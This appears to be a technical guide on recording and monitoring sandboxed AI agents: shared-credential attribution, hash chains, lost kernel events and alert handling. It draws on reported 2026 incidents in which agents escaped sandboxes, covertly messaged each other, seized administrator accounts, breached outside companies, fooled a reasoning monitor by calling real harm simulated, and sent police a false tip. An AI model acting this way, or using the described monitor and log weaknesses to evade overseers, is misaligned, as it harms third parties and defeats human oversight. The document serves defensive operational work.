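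The exchange later grew much larger. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July in a collection that investigators recovered. During the same months, agents broke through the environment's controls and reached the internet, but they did not need to do so to exchange messages.

### One request with a shared credential and with one per run

In this invented example, a public registry reports that a company's mirror downloaded a package called `tinyparse` at 10:14:05. The package has turned out to be malicious, and the company wants to know which run requested it. Three runs were active at the time, and their proxy did not decrypt traffic to the mirror.

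With a shared credential, the records look like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Public registry | 10:14:05, the company's mirror downloads `tinyparse` |
| Mirror | 10:14:04, account `research` requests `tinyparse`; no stored copy |
| Sandbox proxy | 10:14:04, runs 4821, 4822 and 4830 each contact the mirror; all allowed |

The investigator can trace the download only as far as the mirror, because any of the three runs could have made the request. The mirror's log might also include a network address, which would identify the run if each container had its own. But if all the traffic arrives through one proxy, the address is the same for every run. The investigator would then have to search all three transcripts, and the request may not appear in any of them if a script made it without printing anything.

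With a credential for each run, only the mirror's entry changes:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Public registry | 10:14:05, the company's mirror downloads `tinyparse` |
| Mirror | 10:14:04, account `run-4821` requests `tinyparse`; no stored copy |
| Sandbox proxy | 10:14:04, runs 4821, 4822 and 4830 each contact the mirror; all allowed |

The investigator can now look in run 4821's transcript for the tool call that was running at 10:14:04. But the entry shows only that someone used run 4821's credential. If the agent could read the credential, it could have passed it to another agent, for example in a note.

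### Designing a shared service so that its log is useful

A separate credential for each run should therefore stay outside the sandbox and expire when the run ends. In one method Cloudflare documents, code outside the sandbox looks up a credential by the sandbox's ID and attaches it to the outgoing request. The agent can use the credential but can't copy it. This method works for attribution only if each run has its own sandbox.

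The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also recommends scoped, short-lived credentials in its advice on the incident. It argues that the whole escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure that had more access than it needed.

For every request, the service should log the run's identifier, the item requested, the size, whether the service had a stored copy, and any outside request it made as a result. Without a record of that outside request, an investigator has to match inbound and outbound requests by time, which becomes unreliable on a busy mirror.

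Agents that only install packages don't need permission to upload anything, but read-only access is harder to achieve than it looks. According to METR, the agents that exchanged messages in July needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. An operator should therefore try to create, rename and delete entries with an agent's own permissions instead of relying on the role's name.

A shared cache can change when agents use it even if uploads are banned, because many mirrors store a package the first time someone requests it. Giving each run its own cache prevents agents in one run from detecting requests made in another, but requires repeated downloads and more storage. For evaluations, where the operator usually knows which packages the tasks need, it may be more efficient to fill one cache in advance, using an account that no agent can access, and then lock it.

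Alerts are easiest to set for writes. If agents never need to upload, even one upload deserves attention. Traffic volume is a weaker signal, because legitimate runs vary a lot and a single note adds very little. Monitoring it would still have been useful at OpenAI, where heavy agent activity made the repository unavailable on 4 July. Counting requests per run would have identified the busiest runs, but this also requires separate identities.

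### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first changes on 5 and 6 July, after the outage. It rebuilt the repository, removed the shared credential from new research workloads and restricted the types of requests agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages through the repository again.

Removing the shared credential was therefore not enough to isolate the runs, and it may have done little for attribution. OpenAI describes the requests that restarted the exchange as unauthenticated, so the repository's log would have had no account name to record for them, not even a shared one. Operators have to replace a shared credential with separate ones and make the service reject requests that carry no credential.

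The changes on 20 July went much further. OpenAI initially denied all outbound network access to the workloads in this environment and sharply reduced their connections to WebCache. It also required every workload to run in a microVM and blocked access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the environment. This closed the channel, but a builder whose agents have to install software will still need some package service.

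OpenAI's longer-term plan restricts outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations. For high-risk workloads, it also prohibits reaching the internet through another service, except for a cached service that particular tasks need. One layer at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to prevent a workload from changing its own limits. The plan also includes monitoring approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volume. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused until the new safety and security requirements were in place.

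These measures should make a similar exchange harder to start and easier to notice, but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI could now trace a request at a shared service to the run that made it. Moving workloads into microVMs hides their system calls from sensors on the host. OpenAI is adding what it calls host-level sensors but doesn't specify whether any of them run inside the microVMs. Its plan also doesn't mention a separate credential for each run.

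## Keeping records intact and testing their coverage

Most agent sandboxes are temporary, and a record stored only inside one disappears with it. An operator has to move the records out before the sandbox is deleted and make later changes to them detectable. Unaltered records can still be incomplete, because sensors drop events when a machine is busy and may never record certain kinds of action.

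### How records disappear with the sandbox

Many platforms start every run from a clean disk image and erase the disk afterwards, so that nothing left over from one run affects the next. This is good practice for containment, but it also erases any logs on that disk. Resetting a sandbox mid-run also erases them, and some of the records in the OpenAI case were lost this way.

Crashes and timeouts are harder to plan for, because the sandbox may stop before it exports anything. A crash also destroys events still in memory, even if the disk survives. In their reliability tests, Bühler and colleagues repeated runs that timed out or ended early, and discarded those that still ended early after three more attempts. This is reasonable in a study of typical behaviour, but an operator should keep such runs, because an agent that filled the disk or stopped the recorder may be worth investigating.

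An agent that rewrites the logs is worse than a crash in one respect, since the log that remains may look normal.

### Copying logs out at the end or streaming them

The simplest way to save the records is to copy them out when the run ends, as AgentSpy does. The alternative is to stream each event to a collector outside the sandbox as it happens.

If a sandbox crashes eight minutes into a ten-minute run and the operator planned to copy the log at the end, all eight minutes of events may be lost. Streaming the log during the run limits the loss to events that had not yet left the sandbox. The number of lost events depends on the recorder. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a Linux recorder that holds events in one buffer for up to 0.2 seconds and in a second buffer for up to 1 second. A crash could therefore destroy about the last 1.2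 seconds of events, plus any waiting to be sent. The lost events may include the cause of the crash, so a log on the host or the egress proxy is still useful.

| What happens | Log copied out at the end | Log streamed to a collector |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends normally | Full log | Full log, unless the connection dropped events |
| The sandbox crashes or the platform stops it | Often nothing | Everything except the last moments |
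| The agent takes control of the sandbox | The agent can alter the whole log before the copy | The agent can suppress or falsify only what the collector has not yet received |
| The sandbox cannot reach the collector | No effect until the end | Events wait in the sandbox or disappear |

The sandbox should be able to add records to the collector but not read, change or delete them. The builder also has to decide what happens when the collector is unreachable. Storing events locally and sending them later is enough for a routine coding task, but pausing the agent is safer during a test of dangerous capabilities.

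A sensor sends no events when the agent is idle or when the sensor is broken, so it should also send a numbered signal at regular intervals. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which monitors agents on shared scientific computers. Each machine sends signed bundles of events to a central verifier at set intervals. The verifier also sends random challenges to detect machines that delay their reports.

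The best approach is to stream the events and also copy the full log at the end, because any difference between the two reveals a lost or altered record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a small program that copied each harness's record while the harness was still writing it, so that any later edit would show. This outside log was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

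### Append-only storage and hash chains

Once the records are outside the sandbox, the operator can put them in append-only storage, where new records can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted. Cloud providers offer this as a lock on stored files for a fixed period. The lock protects the records only while it stays in place, so neither the agent's accounts nor the people under investigation should be able to remove it.

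A hash chain makes changes detectable even if someone gets past the lock. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any data into a short value of fixed length. Changing the data changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same value. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*(0) is an agreed starting value. Three events from the test script could form this chain, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

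| *i* | Record | *h*(*i* − 1) | *h*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:03, Python starts | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:14:04, Python connects to 203.0.113.20 | 7c1e | b240 |
| 3 | 10:14:11, Python writes `results.json` | b240 | 91fd |

Suppose someone changes the address in record 2. Its hash changes to, say, e66a, but record 3 still contains the old hash, b240, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. A more careful intruder would also recalculate the hashes of records 2 and 3. The chain would be consistent again, but it would end in a different value, such as 5d03. An auditor who had stored the original final value, 91fd, elsewhere would know that somebody had rewritten the log. Without that stored value, the auditor could not tell the new chain from the original.

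Deleting record 3 would also leave a valid chain, ending at b240. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports this weakness in tests that edited or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated agent events. Checking the chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the change to the last record both times. It never revealed a second, internally consistent version of events, but comparing that version with hashes published earlier revealed it every time.

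The latest hash therefore has to be stored where the intruder cannot change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests a locked storage bucket or a transparency log, which is a public append-only log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, however, that an auditor still has to trust the operator if the operator also runs the append-only log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a public blockchain. They estimate that publishing one hash per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. At one event per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of records without contradicting a published hash. Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend a public chain mainly for disputes between organisations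 that have not agreed on a neutral third party.

### What a valid chain does not prove

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the records since a certain time, but not that they were true or complete when the recorder wrote them.

Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the records of Aider, a coding harness, and then making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, and the chain was valid in all 28.

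Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and asks for one call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing tool calls in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model. The records looked complete, and a hash chain over them would have been valid.

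Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the same problem with an invented company. The signed log of the company's AI agent contains three emails with attachments sent to outside addresses, and the signatures and hashes are correct. The company's mail gateway recorded four such emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Checking the signed log further would not show which of these happened.

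Both works remedy this with a second record that the harness cannot write to. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between harness and model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. They then compared this log with the harness's record, looking for entries missing from either one. The comparison found all 28 false records. In a later test, for which they fixed the rules before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

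The second record should include operating system events as well as the messages. In one experiment, a modified harness changed the output of failing tests to show a pass before sending it to the model. The logged messages contained the same false result. The test process's exit code, logged separately, exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

These results are strong, but they come from only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, and they depend on the harness having no other route to the model. Few builders get such a record by default. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

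### Signed records and trusted hardware

A digital signature shows that whoever held a particular private key approved a record. If the key is in the sandbox, an agent or intruder that takes control there can sign false records from then on, and can also replace earlier records and sign the new versions.

Nitro prevents this by changing its key after every record and overwriting the old one. It calculates a tag, rather than a signature, using a secret that it initially shares with the auditor. An intruder who later gains control finds only the current key, which cannot produce valid tags for earlier records. Nitro also encrypts the tags it stores so that an intruder cannot delete the most recent records and put back an older tag that matches the rest.

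Li and colleagues tested signed records on agents using AEGIS. With reports every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack they implemented, with a median delay of under a second. They assume the attacker starts without administrator rights on the cluster, so the result does not show whether the reports would remain reliable if an agent controlled the sensor.

Running the recorder in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, would make it hard for even the machine's owner to alter the recorder or copy its signing key. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains how such an environment can also prove to an outsider that it is running a particular program unmodified.

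Little work of this kind has been tested on agents' records. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it to future research, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) postpones its study on trusted hardware. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such hardware to language-model agents as a significant engineering challenge. Even if the adaptation worked, the trusted environment would run whatever code it was given, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes. A faulty recorder would therefore produce faulty records with a valid proof. For now, a builder will probably gain more from moving the recorder or collector outside the agent's control.

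### Events lost under load

A recorder in the kernel puts each event in a buffer, a reserved area of memory, and another program takes the events out and saves them. If events arrive faster than this program can save them, the buffer fills up and the kernel discards new events or overwrites old ones.

Suppose the buffer holds 50,000 events, a software build produces 80,000 per second, and the program saves 30,000 per second. The buffer fills after one second, and from then on the recorder loses 50,000 of every 80,000 events, or 62.5%. A buffer twice as large would delay the losses by only one more second.

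Losing even a few events can matter. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which describes a recorder for Android, notes that a single missing `connect` event breaks the chain from a suspicious download to its destination.

#### Measured losses

Researchers have known for years that recorders can lose events under heavy load. In *Ellipsis* (2022), Linux audit lost events from a drone's control software whenever the software's main task ran more than 100 times per second, despite a buffer size of 50,000. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) tested recorders against a program that produced events as fast as it could. Sysdig dropped about a third of the events on single-core machines and more than 98% on 32-core machines, while Linux audit dropped nearly all of them.

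In 2024, R. Sekar and colleagues presented eAudit, which reduced losses considerably. It records system calls with eBPF, gives each processor core its own buffer and handles the most important calls first. Zhao and colleagues later compared it with Nitro and QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident recorder based on Linux audit. They ran seven stress tests, each with 16 threads:

| Recorder | Lowest loss | Highest loss | Loss while compiling the Linux kernel |
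|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 30.9% | 98.0% | 30.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | 9.8% | 52.1% | 9.8% |
| eAudit | 0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Nitro | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |

Adding tamper protection to a recorder that was not designed for it can therefore cause the recorder to lose events. The tags in the second row are the same ones that Nitro uses, but calculating them slowed eAudit so much that it lost up to half the events.

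*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) reports newer tests in which five tools had to record a known number of events, such as 50,000 new processes. Four of the tools turn events into a graph of which process affected which file or connection. These four lost 90% to 100% of the events in most tests, although one, CamFlow, lost none in the process test. The fifth, eAudit, saves the events without building a graph and lost none in any test.

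All these tests put much more load on the recorder than an agent that edits a few files would. Compiling the Linux kernel is probably the closest to heavy agent work, and neither eAudit nor Nitro lost any records in that test. Recorders like these two should keep up with most agents, but a builder who uses Linux audit or a tool that builds graphs should first measure how many records it loses.

#### Reducing and counting losses

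Recording fewer events is the most effective remedy. Houssel and colleagues found that an eBPF program attached only to the agent's container slowed a process-heavy workload by 0.45%. Recording everything and filtering afterwards slowed it by 1.66% and produced twice as many records, half of them from an unrelated container.

Zhao and colleagues also give a rule for the size of Nitro's shared buffer. If *N* processor cores each add up to *S* bytes every *T*₁ seconds, and a program empties the buffer every *T*₂ seconds, the buffer needs at least

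*N* × *S* × *T*₂ ÷ *T*₁ bytes.

At 32 KB per core every 0.2 seconds, 36 cores generate 5,760 KB, or about 6 MB, in 1 second. The chosen buffer size of 64 MB leaves plenty of room for delays, but a larger buffer can contain more unsaved events when the machine crashes.

Many recorders count the events they drop. On Linux, `auditctl -s` shows how many records audit has lost. The operator should export this counter with the events, because it too disappears with the sandbox. Each sensor should also number its records so that the collector can detect records lost in transit. Neither method reveals actions that the sensor was never set up to record, because those actions never enter the buffer or receive a number.

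### Testing coverage with planted actions

An operator can find out what the records miss by running known, harmless actions in a sandbox and counting how many appear in the final store. This extends the method of Houssel and colleagues' loss tests to the whole route from sensor to store. Each action needs a unique mark, such as a random number in a file name. The operator keeps the list of these actions outside the sandbox.

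Suppose 194 of 200 planted actions appear in the records. The measured coverage is 97%, but the true figure could differ because the sample is limited. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99%.

This looks good, but the result could consist of the following:

| Action | Planted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Start a program | 50 | 50 |
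| Read a file | 50 | 50 |
| Write a file | 50 | 50 |
| Connect to a test server | 44 | 44 |
| Write to a file mapped into memory | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 194 |

The recorder never logs the last type of action, so an agent could change any number of files that way without leaving a record. The 97% average barely reflects this gap because the test included so few actions of that type. With 40 actions of each type, the average would have been 80%, but the operator should still report the result for each type separately.

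Cui and colleagues recovered every expected link in their test of Agent-Warden, but the test included only kinds of action that the system records. Agent-Warden misses changes to memory-mapped files and requests made through `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing.

The number of actions to plant depends on how small a loss rate the operator needs to detect. If all 40 planted actions of one type appear in the record, the true loss rate could still be about 7%. To be reasonably sure that it is below 1%, the operator would have to plant about 300 and find every one. These calculations assume that losses are independent, but a full buffer loses many events at once. A test on a quiet machine might not fill the buffer and could find no losses, so the operator should repeat the test during a large build or package installation.

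A recorded action counts only if an investigator could use the record, so the test should also check that each record includes the right run and the details needed to identify the action. Some further checks are worth including:

- The operator stops one sandbox without warning and finds out how recent the last saved record is.
- The test includes actions by a background process that continues after its tool call has ended.
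- The operator repeats the test after every update to the kernel, sensor, harness or provider's service.

A planted-action test covers only the types of action someone thought to plant, so it's useful to compare independent records as well. If the proxy logs a connection that the sensor missed, for instance, the operator can add that type of connection to the next test.

### What to keep and for how long

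#### Storage cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 272 bytes per event for a plain log of simulated agent actions, and 512 bytes for their full format with hashes. System events vary more in size, but 512 bytes is a workable starting estimate. The table assumes 1,000 runs a day, each with 10,000 system events and a 2 MB transcript, and a storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. It also assumes that a snapshot consists of a 10 GB disk and 4 GB of memory. Operators should replace all these assumptions, other than the measured 512 bytes, with their own figures.

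| What the operator keeps | Added per day | Kept for | Total stored | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System events | 5.12 GB | 183 days | 0.94 TB | $19 |
| Transcripts | 2 GB | 183 days | 0.37 TB | $7 |
| Snapshots of every run | 14 TB | 183 days | 2,562 TB | $51,240 |
| Snapshots of 1% of runs | 140 GB | 30 days | 4.2 TB | $84 |

On these assumptions, storage costs don't justify deleting system events or transcripts early. Making the logs searchable can cost much more than storing them, but an operator can keep only the last few weeks searchable and move the rest to cheaper storage.

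#### Snapshots of disk and memory

A disk snapshot preserves files as they were at one moment, sometimes including remains of deleted ones. A memory snapshot can contain running programs, open connections, and data that a program had decrypted or never saved to disk. Neither shows the order of events, so snapshots supplement the event log but don't replace it.

An operator has to take a memory snapshot before the sandbox stops. MicroVMs make this fairly easy. Firecracker can pause a virtual machine and save its memory to a file, but the operator has to copy the disk separately, preferably during the same pause so that the two match. Doing this for every run takes a lot of resources, as the table shows. It is better to take a snapshot when a monitor raises an alert or a run reaches its time limit, and to do the same for a small random sample of runs for comparison.

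#### Secrets and personal data

Agent logs can contain passwords, customer records and private messages, and memory snapshots are likely to include access keys. The easiest way to protect a secret is not to record it. The recorder can replace it with a fingerprint calculated with a separate key, so an investigator can tell that two requests used the same password without seeing the password.

Deleting a record breaks a hash chain, which complicates removing personal data later. aiAuthZ therefore builds the chain from a hash of the content and details such as the decision taken, and stores the encrypted content separately. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted content and adds a record of the deletion. The chain remains valid, and an auditor can still check that the decision took place.

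Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can give an auditor access to three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. To erase an event, the operator has to destroy the key from which that event's key was derived, because anyone with the original key could derive the event's key again. They caution that this may not satisfy the EU's data protection law in every case. A hash can also reveal short or predictable content. Someone who suspects a record contained a particular phone number can hash that number and compare the result with the stored hash, unless the stored hash included a random value that the operator has since deleted.

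Whatever the method, the operator should log each deletion with its date and the rule that required it. An investigator can then tell an expired record from one that never existed.

#### The EU AI Act

Data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, while the EU AI Act requires some of them to keep logs for a minimum period. Its Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. In the version adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require the providers of these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

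These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. As Zhao explains in the article on auditable claims, the logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. A company preparing for either date should check the retention period in the amended text.

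These rules won't cover many sandboxed agents, since an agent is high-risk only because of how people use it or the product it is part of. Zhao also points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A company could keep its transcripts for six months and still have no record of what a script did.

For operators who can choose how long to keep records, six months is a sensible minimum for system events and transcripts, because they cost little to store and some incidents are discovered late. Snapshots and other sensitive content can be deleted much sooner, as long as someone can suspend deletion as soon as an investigation begins.

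## Reading the records in time to act

A complete, unaltered log helps stop an agent only if someone reads it during the run, understands what the entries mean and has the authority to end the run. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of their agents breaking into real companies' systems, but staff at each discovered the break-ins only after another company had disclosed an incident.

### OpenAI's warnings from May to July 2026

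OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through a shared package repository since May, and staff came across parts of this activity several times before the attack on Hugging Face. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date | Recorded | Understood | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message exchange, and some disallowed internet access | The team knew that agents were doing both | OpenAI mentions no decision |
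| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for services that accept connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were exchanging messages through the repository | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the repository failed late on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised account and altered settings | Responders knew that the agents had gained administrator control, but the leaders of incident response did not know about the message exchange | Staff rebuilt the repository with tighter limits and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
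| 11 to 13 July | The agents' transcripts and messages recorded the intrusion at Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI knew about it | None |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI had not connected it with its own agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | At 12:03, the security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the repository | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but saw no link to Hugging Face | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
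| 20 July | Files that agents had stored on an outside platform contained Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had found the repository's address in its own investigation | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut the workloads' network access |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Missing a warning and failing to act on one are separate failures. In May and June, people noticed the activity but did not stop it. During the intrusion, as Forlini points out, the monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation.

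The June decision is easier to understand because ExploitGym tests whether agents can find and exploit security flaws, and a port sweep can look like part of that task. However, this sweep took place in OpenAI's research environment, and agents had created administrator accounts in the repository the day before. Responders found evidence of this account creation only on 5 July. If the on-call staff had checked the repository's list of accounts in June, they might have decided differently.

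By 5 July, some of OpenAI's responders had known about the message exchange for eight days, but incident response leaders had not heard of it or did not realise why it mattered. Operators can reduce this risk by logging every alert they dismiss, with the reason and the systems involved. Anyone who handles a later alert about the same system can then find the earlier one.

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents took control of a host machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

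### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. But they mostly covered internal coding work, and the attack came from a research workload. OpenAI has since extended them to its frontier models' evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). The monitors also check the agent's actions, and OpenAI wants them to cover every workload where a model has tools.

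Alongside its new host-level sensors, OpenAI is adding the same minimum level of monitoring across its research systems. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate run has a reason to touch. Tripwires should cause few false alarms, so they could be useful in a test like ExploitGym, where much of the permitted activity looks suspicious.

The new procedure has two separate 30-minute limits. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

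Under this procedure, staff would have had to pause the runs by 13:03 on 19 July, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. But the first limit starts when a monitor flags the activity, not when the agent acts, so OpenAI could meet its target even if the flag came hours later.

The procedure also depends on staff answering the alert and being able to find every affected run. OpenAI is working on a system that ends evaluations automatically if nobody responds. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which the company announced on 9 November.

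OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring that come before human review. The first uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The others are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the system as it stood on 21 July and found new weaknesses, but did not evaluate the changes then in progress.

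#### Would the new monitors have prevented the attack?

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This retrospective test is weaker evidence than a warning about an unknown incident would be, because OpenAI developed the monitors after studying the attack and knew what they needed to detect. OpenAI also does not report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised on ordinary runs in the same weeks.

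The statement also doesn't give the time of the page. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, about three days before the first confirmed breach. If the page came just over a day before the breach, the agents had been out for about two days. Responders would still have had enough time to stop the runs if they had taken the page seriously. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

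### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works for measuring common behaviour but poorly for finding one serious run, because an operator who reviews a random 5% of transcripts has a 95% chance of missing it.

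In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, which the company considered much less severe. In some, Claude worked around restrictions on data or on its own tools. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form on a real website.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police also had a record of it but didn't know, because the email notifying them had gone to spam.

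A monitor that checked only for sandbox escapes would have missed the false homicide tip, because the agent used a public form on a website it was allowed to visit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

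A rule that flagged every submission to an outside website might have raised an alert in a large share of runs in this test, because the agent's job was to invent and perform tasks on random web pages. Blocking submissions would have been simpler. Anthropic has gone further and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

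### How Anthropic searched past transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, Anthropic explains that it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

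That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, and found a fourth incident among them. The incident dated from January, so its record had existed for about seven months.

The second search was far broader and covered about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents. It had two stages:

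1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This makes it much less likely that Anthropic has overlooked another serious incident, but the search had several weak points. The first stage could flag a transcript only if it contained signs of internet access, so it could miss an existing script that contacted an outside server without printing the address. An egress proxy's log would be a better place to start.

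The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four cases are too few to measure its reliability. By the Wilson method used in the previous section, a search that finds four out of four could still be missing almost half of such incidents. That calculation also assumes the four are a random sample, but they are the incidents Anthropic had already found.

The result, "no other cases of similar or worse severity", also applies only to serious incidents, so it does not mean that nothing else happened. Anthropic found the police tip 19 days after it published the results of the search, and it does not state whether the search included that transcript.

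### Choosing a monitor

The earlier section on system events recommended fixed rules for actions that are never acceptable and a model to rank the rest. Anthropic's tests of several monitors on its three main incidents show a further risk in relying on a model. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped only two of the three incidents.

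Newer monitors, which review the chain of thought after a run, missed the most serious incident. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. The monitor accepted this claim and concluded that the agent was doing no real harm.

Reasoning is still worth monitoring, since OpenAI found that its agents' chains of thought were very explicit about attempts to deceive the graders. But an operator should also have a monitor that judges only the actions and network records, so that the agent's explanation cannot influence it.

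A live monitor can prevent harm. Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But every false alarm ends a legitimate run. A later review can take longer, use a stronger model and consider the whole run, but it can only limit the consequences.

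Long runs are an exception. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an hourly review could have interrupted them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored their internal coding agents but paid less attention to evaluations, even though cyber evaluations run with some safeguards deliberately turned off. An operator should list every place where an agent can run commands, including at outside partners, and record which monitor covers it. Anthropic now asks partners that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to continuously monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network activity.

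If resources are scarce, it is reasonable to limit coverage to the most capable models, as OpenAI does for its evaluations and training runs, because those models can do the most damage. But any agent with internet access needs at least some basic rules. The false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

The person who receives an alert should be able to stop the run without asking anyone else. UK AISI's response to an incident in an evaluation that began on 25 July is a useful comparison with OpenAI's response. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, reports that UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. UK AISI stopped the related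 evaluations, isolated the machines, and contained the activity about an hour after detecting it.

The response was quick, but it came three days after the evaluation began. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a connection to an outside host was not suspicious in itself. A stricter list of permitted destinations might have triggered an alert sooner.

### How many alerts people can review

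Every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and an operator can estimate the total before turning a monitor on:

reviewer hours per day = runs per day × false-alarm rate × minutes per alert ÷ 60

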